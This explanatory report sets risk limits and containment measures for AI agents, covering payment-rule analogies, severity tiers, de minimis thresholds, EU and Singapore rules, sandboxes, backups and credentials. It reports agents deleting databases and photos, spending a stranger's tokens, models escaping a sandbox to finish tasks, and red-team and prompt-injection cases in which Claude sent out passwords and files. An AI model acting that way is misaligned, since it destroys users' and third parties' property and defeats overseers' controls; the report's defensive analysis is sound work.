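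Small payments have a simpler exemption that doesn't depend on fraud rates. Customers can make online payments of up to €30 without the check until the total since the last check passes €100 or the number of payments passes five, depending on which cap the provider uses. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 per payment and either €150 or five payments since the last check. Without a cap on the total or the number of payments, a thief could take any amount in small steps. An agent with a saved credit card needs the same kind of cap, because a limit on each purchase doesn't stop it from making hundreds of purchases.

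These figures may change because the EU is replacing the directive behind them with a Payment Services Regulation, on which negotiators reached a provisional deal in November 2025. The European Commission's 2023 proposal left exemptions to technical standards that the European Banking Authority would draft, so the limits can change separately from the main law. The current limits for real payments are in the technical standards in force.

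### What carries over to agents

The five practices also differ in who does the checking and in what happens when someone exceeds the limit:

| Practice | What it counts | Exposure | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's tolerability limits | Deaths | A year, for one person or one site | The employer, then HSE's inspectors | The activity changes or stops, with rare exceptions |
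| IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures of a safety function | One demand or one hour | Appointed assessors, then the operator | The operator requests a modification |
| FAA's scale | Failures, by severity | One flight hour, averaged over all airplanes of a model | The manufacturer, then the FAA | The manufacturer must change the design to comply |
| Error budget | Failed requests | Usually four weeks or a quarter | The team's monitoring | Releases stop |
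| EU payment rules | Fraudulent share of payment value | 90 days | The provider, its auditors and the regulator | The exemption ends after two quarters |

The payment rules seem the closest match for routine agent tasks. Payments, like agents' actions, are numerous and mostly harmless, and computers log every one. The rules also let a provider skip checks based on its measured record, and specify in advance when it loses that exemption. But customers usually complain when money disappears from their accounts, while an agent's mistake can go unnoticed. OpenAI took three months to find out that its model had spent a stranger's test tokens. A company that counts only reported mistakes could therefore check its agents less than their actual record justifies.

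Severity tiers are easy to adapt from aviation to AI agents, because they require only an agreed scale and the principle that worse harms should be rarer. Anthropic's 0–10 harm scale could replace the FAA's classes.

HSE's limits on the risk of death don't carry over to lost files, even when converted into money. The limits for workers and the public rest on the principle that nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk, whatever the benefit to others. That principle rarely applies to lost files, except perhaps when they belong to someone who never agreed to the agent's use. HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million in 2001, which would make a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death equal to an expected loss of £100 a year, a figure a company could apply to its files. However, HSE uses the £1 million to compare safety measures rather than to set these limits, and says that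 it isn't the value society would put on a real person's life.

Even limits on deaths vary widely between industries. In an earlier document on nuclear power, HSE noted that the limits are not exactly the same for every industrial risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. Having to invent limits for agents is therefore less unusual than a company may think.

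### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A limit can apply to the risk itself or to something easier to measure. Koessler and colleagues use the term "risk threshold" for a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs additional safeguards, such as the ability to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model.

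Risk thresholds concern the harm that people care about, and they put different dangers on one scale, so a company can direct its safety effort to where it reduces the most risk. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk turned up was acceptable. The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. A strict threshold can also tempt companies to produce low estimates. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar problem in safety engineering, "paper safety", in which the documents merely confirm a decision already made.

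Koessler and colleagues recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company first defines a risk threshold, then models how a capability could lead to harm and works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed that threshold. Day-to-day decisions depend mainly on the capability threshold, because companies can more reliably test whether a model has crossed it. The researchers think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve.

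Their subject is rare, high-stakes decisions about whole models. Deciding whether an agent may delete a branch is different, partly because small mistakes happen often enough to be counted, which makes the main objection to risk thresholds much weaker for them. The objection still applies to the loss of a production database, because most companies will never have seen an agent cause one.

Capability is also a poor guide to the risk of routine tasks. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed no special ability, only a token that permitted deletion. A more capable model might have checked what the token could do, but it might also have been better at finding tokens. An agent's access matters more and is easy to inspect. A company could use a risk threshold to set a rule such as "no agent may access production data unless there is a tested backup it can't access". This rule works like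 a capability threshold but applies to permissions.

### Candidate limits by severity

The limits at the end of this section are examples for an imaginary small firm whose agents take 100,000 actions a year. They use Anthropic's 0–10 harm scale with invented dollar amounts. Each limit covers a full year because the owner has to absorb the year's total losses, however many actions caused them.

Whoever sets the limits has to choose how steeply they fall as losses grow. If a loss ten times as large has to be ten times as rare, the expected loss stays the same in every tier. Under the Dutch nuclear rules that Koessler and colleagues describe, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times as unlikely. The limits here are also steeper than proportional, because the firm might not survive a $1 million loss. At the top of each range, the expected loss falls from $5,000 a year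 for trivial mistakes to $1,000 a year for losses of $1 million.

Each limit covers all the harms in its tier combined. A firm that prefers separate limits for deletions, payments and leaks would have to set each one below the combined limit. US regulators of rocket launches, by contrast, merged three limits of 30 in a million, each for a different kind of accident, into a single limit of 100 in a million.

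The firm cannot verify its strictest limits by counting failures. Anthropic found that 0.8% of actions among its customers were irreversible, and if the same share applies here, the firm has 800 irreversible actions a year. To keep the risk of losing the production database within 1 in 1,000 a year, the average risk per irreversible action can be no more than about 1 in 800,000. The firm would need many centuries of records to confirm such a rate, so the upper tiers also have conditions that someone can inspect.

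The firm that makes the agent needs another limit. If it has 100,000 customers like this one, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 for each means about 100 lost databases a year. No single customer would notice that total, but the firm should. The last row sets a limit for flaws that hit many customers at once, much as HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 people.

A firm whose only product is its database may want a stricter limit than the one shown, while someone working on a hobby project may accept a looser one. Where staff already do the same tasks, the fairest comparison is between the agent's losses and those the staff cause. The EU's AI Act requires the residual risk of high-risk systems to be acceptable but sets no numerical limit.

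| Severity (0–10) | Example | Illustrative limit | Condition or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2, up to $100 | Unwanted groceries | 50 a year | Restore approvals when the budget runs out |
| 3–4, up to $1,000 | A day of one person's work lost | 4 a year | Review every case and restore approvals after the fourth |
| 5–6, up to $30,000 | Several weeks of a team's work lost | 1 in 10 a year | Keep a tested way to undo the action |
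| 7–8, up to $1 million | Production database lost for good | 1 in 1,000 a year | No single action can cause it |
| 9–10, over $1 million | All source code leaked | 1 in 100,000 a year | The agent has no access that would allow it |
| 7 or above, for 100 or more customers at once | One flaw deletes many firms' databases | 1 in 100 a year, for the agent's maker | Release new versions to a few customers first |

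## When a small risk may be ignored, and who may accept it

A firm that tolerates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing its database has considered the risk and accepted it, whereas a firm using a de minimis threshold would leave any sufficiently small risk out of its decision. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) gives the example of a patient who may accept a high risk of side effects because the medicine's benefit is large, even though the risk is not negligible. Some versions of the threshold apply to the probability of harm alone, and others to the expected loss.

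### The case for ignoring small risks

The main argument for a threshold is that attention is limited. Spending one minute checking each of the 100,000 actions that a small firm's agents take in a year would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a full-time job. People already ignore small risks in daily life. The philosopher Martin Smith, for example, would leave the risk of a fatal car accident out of an everyday decision.

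If a strict duty not to cause harm covered even the smallest risks, it might forbid almost everything. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, give the example of driving to the supermarket. The drive slightly delays other people, which can change when some of them conceive children, and therefore who comes to exist. Some of those children or their descendants will cause fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened. Others will save lives, but on many moral views, causing a death counts for more than saving a life. Nearly every action has both kinds of effect, so those views seem to imply that people should do as little as possible.

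MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and use it to argue against the moral views behind it. The harms they discuss are remote and unforeseeable, unlike the loss of a database. But a ban on any chance of foreseeable harm would paralyse an agent in much the same way, because the agent could never delete a file.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject the idea that a risk of any harm may be ignored if its probability is below a single threshold. They imagine a button that brings a modest benefit but has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. You are about to press it when you learn that it could kill a million people instead, with the same probability. If only the probability mattered, this news would make no difference, which can't be right. An acceptable threshold would at least have to be lower for worse harms.

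### Where to put the threshold

Lundgren and Stefánsson report and extend objections that the philosopher Martin Peterson made in 2002 to several ways of setting a threshold below which risks may be ignored. One proposal is to ignore any risk no greater than the same kind of risk in nature. But some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious, and some artificial risks have no natural counterpart. For an agent, the closest equivalent to a natural risk level is the rate at which staff lose files, but a company whose staff lose many files has no reason to ignore further losses.

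Another proposal is to ignore harm that nobody could later detect. Peterson answers it with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point:

- From about zero to 0.5%: investigators can identify the individual victims.
- From 1% to 1.5%: statistics reveal the extra deaths, but not which people the substance killed.
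- From 10% to 10.5%: the extra deaths disappear in random variation.

The three substances are equally dangerous, so ignoring only the last would make no sense. Similarly, an agent's mistakes would stand out in a tidy company but go unnoticed in a chaotic one.

Peterson also considers any exact threshold arbitrary, because nobody can explain why a risk of 1 in a million matters and a very slightly smaller one doesn't. He settles for a vague threshold, with some risks clearly below it and others clearly above. Software that allows or blocks actions needs an exact one, so whoever sets it must accept some arbitrariness. That seems a minor problem, since speed limits are arbitrary in the same way. A more serious problem is that the same risk can be above or below the threshold depending on how someone describes it.

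### One deletion job in 1,000 calls

Suppose an agent has to delete the folders of 1,000 former clients. Each deletion has a 1 in 20,000 chance of destroying records that the company still needs, at a cost of $20,000, which the company counts as serious harm. The company ignores any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. (All these figures are invented.)

If the agent deletes the folders one at a time, each call carries half the threshold risk, so nobody looks at any of them. If it deletes them all with one command, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is

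1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^1,000 ≈ 4.9%

This is nearly 500 times the threshold, although the folders and the danger are the same in both cases. A threshold on expected loss has the same weakness. Each call has an expected loss of $1, which most companies would ignore, but the whole job has an expected loss of $1,000.

An agent may stay under a per-action risk threshold without trying to avoid a check. Programmers might reasonably write the same job as a loop or as a single command, so whether it falls under the threshold depends partly on programming style.

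Lundgren and Stefánsson illustrate the general point with a risk spread across a whole population, where each locality could treat its own share as negligible even though one death is almost certain overall. The risk of driving adds up in a similar way. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures that the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and that about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal. Together these imply a roughly 1% lifetime chance of being in a fatal accident, built up over thousands of trips on which the risk seemed too small to consider.

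### Which replies survive

Applying the threshold to the whole job solves the problem of the 1,000 calls, but the company may run 50 such jobs a year, so the threshold would have to cover the year as well. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. A regulator assessing one chemical would have to consider everyone it might ever affect, along with other chemicals that people may introduce later, so the threshold would no longer save effort as intended.

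This objection is weaker for a company's agents, because the company can log every action and total the risk to its own data over a year. But someone has to estimate the small risks to total them, so the company is no longer ignoring them, and the threshold has become an ordinary limit on total risk. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, also concluded that people should judge such thresholds by the whole portfolio of risks. He expected the thresholds to be harmless or helpful in most cases, but warned that the actual threshold can end up far from the nominal one.

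Applying the threshold to the whole job also doesn't help if the mistakes are linked. If the agent might be working from the wrong list, all 1,000 deletions could go wrong together. The chance of any harm could then be 1 in 20,000 for the entire job, which is still below the threshold, but the loss would be $20 million if it happened.

Another reply is to use the threshold only to decide which actions to examine. Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that even this would help people with limited time, again because small risks add up. It can work if the risk from unexamined actions still counts towards a limit. Suppose the small firm reserves a tenth of its 1 in 1,000 yearly limit on losing the database for actions that nobody examines. Spread over 100,000 actions, that allows each a risk of 1 in a billion. Nobody could confirm such a low rate by counting failures, but one can sometimes show that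 an action can't reach the database at all. Screening actions by what they can reach is therefore more practical than screening them by estimated probability.

A tiny estimate can also be less reliable than it looks. Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that the chance that the experts are wrong can outweigh the risk they calculated. Suppose a calculation gives 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it overlooks something that makes the real risk 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. PocketOS's team thought of its token as a way to manage web domains, so they would probably have put the chance that it would delete a database near zero.

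The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how Dayos, an automation firm, screens tasks without estimating tiny probabilities. Dayos scored each type of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. An engineer must approve its work on another 30%, and it never handles the remaining 10%. Every two weeks, a reviewer checks a sample of the requests handled without an engineer. This seems a sensible use of a threshold, although Dayos may be wrong to treat password resets as fully reversible. A reset that lets an impostor into an account could do lasting damage.

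A strict threshold also leads to bad choices when a precaution has no downside. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine two playground paints that are identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. If that chance is below the threshold, the paints count as equally good, though anyone would choose the safer one. An agent often has a similar choice between deleting a folder permanently and moving it to the trash. It should therefore take easy precautions with every action, including those nobody examines.

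Other repairs to the principle don't help much with agents. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) discusses ignoring a risk only when people know enough about it. But even if the 1 in 20,000 figure were perfectly reliable, the risk would still add up over 1,000 calls. Smith would sort risks by how abnormal the harmful event would be, instead of how improbable. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) gives three arguments against this, and Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Whoever is right, deleting a user's home folder is highly abnormal, but companies shouldn't ignore the risk.

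### Weighing expected loss instead

The main alternative is to drop the threshold and weigh each action's expected loss against its benefit. Expected losses add up even if the mistakes are linked, so a thousand calls with an expected loss of $1 each come to $1,000, the same as for the single command. Splitting the job therefore doesn't change the decision. If deleting a folder saves 50 cents in storage, the deletion isn't worthwhile one folder at a time or all at once.

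Expected-value calculations have trouble with very large, very unlikely outcomes. The best-known example is the St. Petersburg game, which involves gains rather than harms. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay even $100 to play. Ignoring results less likely than 1 in a million reduces the expected winnings to $19. Some philosophers therefore defend ignoring probabilities below a threshold. Lundgren and Stefánsson set this argument aside, partly because infinite sequences have little practical relevance.

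The problem could still affect an agent when the stakes are finite. Suppose someone suggests that deleting a branch has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1,000, which would rule out the deletion. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, the expected loss is only $1. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these probabilities, so the decision would rest on a guess.

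Weighing expected loss seems better for everyday mistakes, because companies can measure how often they happen and what they cost. Neither method is reliable for enormous losses, and it is safer to remove the access that makes such losses possible than to argue about how likely they are.

Expected loss is also the same no matter who bears it, so a $1,000 loss to a stranger cancels out a $1,000 saving for the user, even if the stranger never agreed to the risk.

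### Whose acceptance counts

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) begins by identifying who faces the risk, who benefits and who decides. Someone who lets an agent tidy their own laptop has all three roles, and can accept a large risk to their own files. When an agent cleans up a team's shared branches, the user decides, but colleagues may lose work. The owner of the wallet that OpenAI's model spent from faced the risk without deciding or gaining anything. The people who arrived to collect rental cars after PocketOS lost its database didn't decide either, though they may have benefited a little from cheaper or better booking software.

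Getting everyone's consent in advance is impossible, so some risks to other people need a different justification. On one view in the ethics of risk, everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage can override that right. A team that agrees on rules for agents in its shared repository could meet this condition, because each member benefits from the agents and risks losing some work. The wallet's owner was not part of such an arrangement. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* says that rights may lose their force when the probability of harm is small enough, but that nobody has found a credible way to say how small. It adds that the benefits should matter too.

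Acceptance also means little without knowledge of the risk and some control over it, which are unevenly distributed:

| Party | What they can know | What they can control | Which risks they can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Which files matter and what the request meant | Instructions, approvals and their own backups | Those to their own files and money |
| Deploying organisation | What its systems hold and who depends on them | Permissions, company backups and which tasks agents get | Those to its own data and money |
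| Developer | Failures across many customers | Training, default settings and built-in checks | Those to its own business, but not its customers' losses |
| Third party | Often not even that an agent is involved | Very little before the harm happens | Those to their own property, if someone asks them |

The Codex users who turned off the sandbox accepted some risk, but they could hardly have known that the model might confuse a temporary folder with their home folder. OpenAI was better placed to find out, because it could compare failures across many users. How well users understand the risk they accept depends on what the developer tells them, and they learn little from a general warning that some risk remains.

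Being able to open the production database doesn't give an employee the authority to risk it. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. This is a useful minimum, but it wouldn't have protected PocketOS, whose team presumably had the right to delete its own database. A company also needs to decide who may let an agent use a permission like that.

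### Residual risk under EU and Singapore rules

The EU's AI Act regulates residual risk in high-risk systems, which exclude most coding agents. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in which stand-alone systems can count as high-risk, so an agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify. The Act's risk-management rules concern risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so they cover the loss of a database only if it harms people in one of those ways.

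For systems that do qualify, the current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, to be one that "is judged to be acceptable". Without the overall test, a provider could divide one large risk into many small hazards, each acceptable by itself. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for what it can't eliminate, and inform the organisations that deploy the system. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand. The article doesn't specify to whom the risk must be acceptable.

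These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products.

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticized the Commission's first draft, which required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible" regardless of cost. Companies wouldn't know where to stop, because they could always take one more precaution. After the Commission insisted on a similarly strict reading for medical devices, some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

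The two researchers preferred the standard of reasonableness in negligence law, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of a precaution and the usefulness it would take away. By this standard, an agent should ask before deleting branches on a shared server, because asking takes seconds and the work may belong to someone else. Asking before every edit would remove most of the benefit of using an agent.

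People can disagree about what is reasonable, and AI companies have a financial interest in settling doubts in their own favour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore wanted decision-makers to lean towards caution when uncertain, and suggested ALARP as one suitable test. They also wanted regulators and affected people to have a say. The adopted article partly meets these aims. It requires reductions only as far as "technically feasible" and covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce. But it omits the European Parliament's proposal to involve outside experts and stakeholders where relevant, which could have given third parties some influence. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, written after the Act's adoption, says further guidance is needed.

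IMDA's framework for Singapore covers agents directly and leaves the organisation that deploys them to decide whether the residual risk is tolerable and can be accepted. Like the EU, it sets no numerical limit. It recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and suggests that organisations let users add their own limits, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. Organisations should clarify in contracts which obligations fall on outside suppliers. If a contract leaves gaps, they should reconsider whether the agent fits their risk tolerance. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

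IMDA also wants organisations to tell users what an agent can do, which data it can access and what users are responsible for. That information doesn't help people who are unaware that an agent can access their data or money. The organisation can protect them only by limiting what the agent can access.

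## Reducing the risk with sandboxes, backups and narrow permissions

Containment reduces the harm an agent's mistakes can do by limiting what the agent can reach. An agent that confuses a test database with the live one will do so just as often inside a sandbox, but the mistake does little harm if the agent can't reach the live one. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown with the access people give their agents. By May 2026, Anthropic's developers routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to do a year earlier.

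A firm should contain its agents before it accepts any risk, partly because containment doesn't depend on an estimate of that risk. If the agents have no access to the production database, nobody has to work out how often they would delete it, and the firm can reserve its yearly risk limit of 1 in 1,000 for the few tasks that need access. Containment also works whichever model is running, since the agent can't change a folder it has no permission to edit.

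Checks on the agent's behaviour also cannot distinguish some harmful requests from ordinary ones. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking prompt that included sending cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing traffic and on which files the agent can read work in such a case.

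### Operating-system sandboxes

A coding agent normally runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. In a sandbox, the operating system runs the agent's commands with fewer permissions and blocks any attempt to exceed them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that programs started by those commands have the same limits, so a test script can't exceed them either.

macOS has a built-in sandbox, Seatbelt, which restricts a command to what a written profile allows. Linux provides separate mechanisms for different restrictions. According to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, OpenAI's Codex used Landlock to control which files a command could change. It blocked network connections with seccomp, which filters programs' requests to the core of the operating system. Codex now uses bubblewrap instead of Landlock by default.

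Windows had no suitable sandbox for OpenAI's Codex agent. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version that changed settings so that common tools would fail to connect to the internet. Some harmless programs would have ignored those settings, and malicious ones certainly could have. OpenAI's current version runs commands as a separate Windows user whose outgoing traffic the firewall blocks. Anyone assessing a sandbox should check whether the operating system enforces each limit or whether programs can ignore it.

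A sandbox prevents harm outside its boundary but leaves everything inside exposed. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, published by Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes an investor who asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to organize his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to touch only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files. Cowork runs its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has opened to it, so the photos were presumably in one of those folders. Cowork also has a setting that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. That setting would probably have saved the photos, although an agent could still overwrite files.

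A sandbox can also fail. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped one to finish a task, with no attacker involved. It says more capable models are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid. In its experience, long-established components held up, but the software it built around them had flaws.

### How Codex limits its agent

Codex combines a sandbox with an approval policy. By default on a user's own computer, the agent can read files almost anywhere but change them only in the workspace, which consists of the project folder and some temporary folders. It has no network access, and it needs approval to go beyond these limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that the folder holding git's records is read-only even inside the workspace. An agent can therefore ruin the current files but not their history. The developer who lost 48,218 files to Claude Code also lost the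 files' history.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the reasons for Codex's two main limits. Restricting changes to the workspace protects the rest of the computer from unintended edits. Turning off the network reduces the risk of prompt injection, leaks and accidental connections to malicious sites. It also protects remote systems. PocketOS's agent was a different product, but under Codex's defaults it couldn't have sent its deletion command to Railway without asking first.

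Some ordinary work needs the network, though. OpenAI first offered the cloud version of Codex with no internet access during tasks, but agents sometimes had to install missing software, and users wanted to decide for themselves. Users can now allow particular sites or the whole internet. Allowing a site may let the agent do more than the user intended. Someone outside Anthropic reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork send out a user's files through an address that Cowork needed to run. "The sandbox worked perfectly," Anthropic wrote, but the data still got out. The company fixed the flaw and now thinks of allowing an address as allowing every function available there.

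Users can also give Codex full access, which removes both the sandbox and the approvals:

| | Default on the user's computer | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| Changing files | Workspace only, with git's history protected | Any file the user can change |
| Network | Off unless the user allows it | Unrestricted |
| Web search | Stored copies of pages by default | Live pages by default |
| Going beyond the limits | Requires approval | There are no limits to go beyond |
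| What can stop a bad command | The model's training, the operating system and the approval step | The model's training |

Most of the users whose home folders Codex deleted had turned on full access. With the default settings, the operating system would have blocked the deletion, unless the user had made the home folder the workspace.

As a middle option between the two settings, users can approve individual commands that have to run outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed a review. They call the snapshot illustrative, and the ratio will vary with the kind of work, but the figures suggest that the sandbox's limits don't interfere with most coding.

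*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes administrator settings that prevent the company's employees from giving Codex full access. Codex can connect to expected sites, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and can't connect to blocked ones.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A sandbox on a laptop offers little protection to a remote system once the agent has network access and a password or token for that system. The permissions attached to the password or token determine what the agent can do there. The PocketOS deletion would have failed if the token had been limited to managing web domains or to staging. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data.

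An expiry time limits how long a forgotten or stolen token is dangerous. If the token used in the PocketOS deletion had expired an hour after the team finished setting up its domains, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it. Expiry wouldn't have interrupted the deletion itself, which took nine seconds. Cowork gives each session its own token with reduced permissions, separate from the user's login. The cloud version of Codex makes passwords available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts work.

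Another approach is to keep the credential where the agent can't read it. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a program outside the sandbox that adds the credential to requests for approved sites. This prevents the agent from leaking the credential, but the agent can still use all of its permissions. If those include deleting a database, hiding the credential doesn't reduce the danger of an accidental deletion.

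Default settings may not protect credentials. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Even then, sandboxed commands can read most of the machine, including files where programmers commonly keep cloud passwords, unless the user blocks those files. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, and the agent's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules.

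### Version control and backups

Version control keeps earlier versions of a project's files, so most bad edits are easy to undo. Codex recommends its default mode for folders under version control and read-only access for other folders. Anthropic lets auto mode edit project files without a classifier check, since people can review the edits through version control. Version control doesn't protect work that nobody has saved to it, and OpenAI warns that a simple instruction like "reset the branch" can lead to a command that discards this work. Auto mode's classifier now receives a list of these unsaved changes before it evaluates such commands.

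A database needs backups, usually snapshots, which are complete copies from one moment. In an invented example, an agent has a 1 in 100 chance each year of deleting a firm's database, and losing it permanently would cost $500,000. The firm copies the database every hour to a separate account that the agent has no password for, and regularly practises restoring it. Restoring takes an hour and costs $500, including re-entering the latest orders, but 1 restoration in 50 fails.

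| Backup | Chance of permanent loss in a year | Expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | $5,000 |
| Separate account | 1 in 5,000 | About $105 |
| Same credentials, and half of the deletions also remove the backup | About 1 in 200 | About $2,550 |
| Same volume, so that every deletion removes the backup | 1 in 100 | $5,000 |

The agent makes the same mistake equally often in every row, but with the separate backup, the mistake usually results in an hour's work. Only that backup meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. Its figure of 1 in 5,000 comes from multiplying 1 in 100 by 1 in 50, which is valid because a failed restoration is independent of the agent's mistake. If the same credentials can reach both copies, one mistake can remove both, so the probabilities can't be multiplied this way.

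The 1 in 50 figure also has to come from practice restorations, because a firm that has never restored its database doesn't know whether it can. Backups can be too old, like PocketOS's three-month-old copy, or too recent. If an agent corrupts some records and nobody notices for a month, a firm that keeps backups for a week will have only corrupted copies. Restoring a backup also can't reverse a payment or the leak of a file.

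### Delayed deletion and payment limits

A delay makes a deletion reversible for a fixed time. The trash folder on a personal computer works similarly, usually without a deadline, but it protects only files that are moved to it. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the command that erased Matt Shumer's files bypassed the trash and deleted them permanently. Some deletions on Railway also bypassed its 48-hour delay until after the PocketOS deletion.

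Someone also has to notice a mistaken deletion before it becomes final. With a 48-hour delay, a deletion at 6 p.m. on Friday becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most staff are back at work. A week-long delay would cover weekends and most holidays but use some extra storage. Long delays are less suitable for data that a firm has to erase promptly, such as records a customer has asked it to remove.

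A spending cap limits the loss without anyone estimating a probability. An agent that pays with a $100 prepaid card can lose at most $100, provided the card doesn't refill automatically. If the trading bot Lobstar Wilde had controlled a wallet holding only one day's spending, it couldn't have sent away $441,000. A cap doesn't prevent small unwanted purchases, such as the $31.43 eggs Operator bought. It also protects only the account it is set on, so a limit on OpenAI's own wallet wouldn't have helped the stranger whose test tokens OpenAI's model spent.

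A holding period delays a payment, perhaps for a day, so that the user can cancel it before the money leaves. This suits rent and suppliers' invoices better than groceries, and it only helps if the user checks the list of waiting payments. To keep that list short enough to read, a firm could release payments under $50 immediately and hold larger ones for a day (illustrative figures).

### How people loosen the limits

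These protections work only while people leave them on, and many don't. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule that allowed an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives. Someone who writes such a rule may only want to run tests without interruption, but the rule allows almost anything. In total, 49.5% of users had hand-written rules for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

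A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of the bypassed sessions may have been well contained, because Anthropic provides an isolated environment for running Claude Code without approvals. The company published the figures to support making auto mode, which ignores the broadest rules, the default. But Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habit among OpenAI staff, a sizable minority of whom let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox.

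Suppose a limit prevents 95% (an invented figure) of serious harms when it is on, and people turn it off in a quarter of sessions. If the sessions are otherwise equally risky, the limit prevents 71% of serious harms overall, and 87% of the remaining harm occurs in the sessions without it. Improving the limit so that it prevents 99% when on would raise the overall figure to 74%, while keeping it on in a fifth of the sessions where people now turn it off would raise it to 76%.

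A stricter limit can increase risk if it annoys people enough that they turn it off. Trębacz and colleagues give this annoyance as one reason users switch to full access. A sandbox can reduce the annoyance because the agent doesn't need to ask permission for actions inside it. Anthropic says its sandbox cut permission requests by 84%.

### Fixed limits and model-based checks

When Anthropic launched auto mode, the programmer Simon Willison objected to relying on one model to check another. His main complaint in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) was that such checks are non-deterministic, so they may allow an action one time and block it another. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. He also noted that auto mode lets agents install software packages that a project already lists, even though an attacker may have tampered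 with one, as had happened to LiteLLM that morning. A sandbox wouldn't recognize a bad package either, but it would limit what the package could reach.

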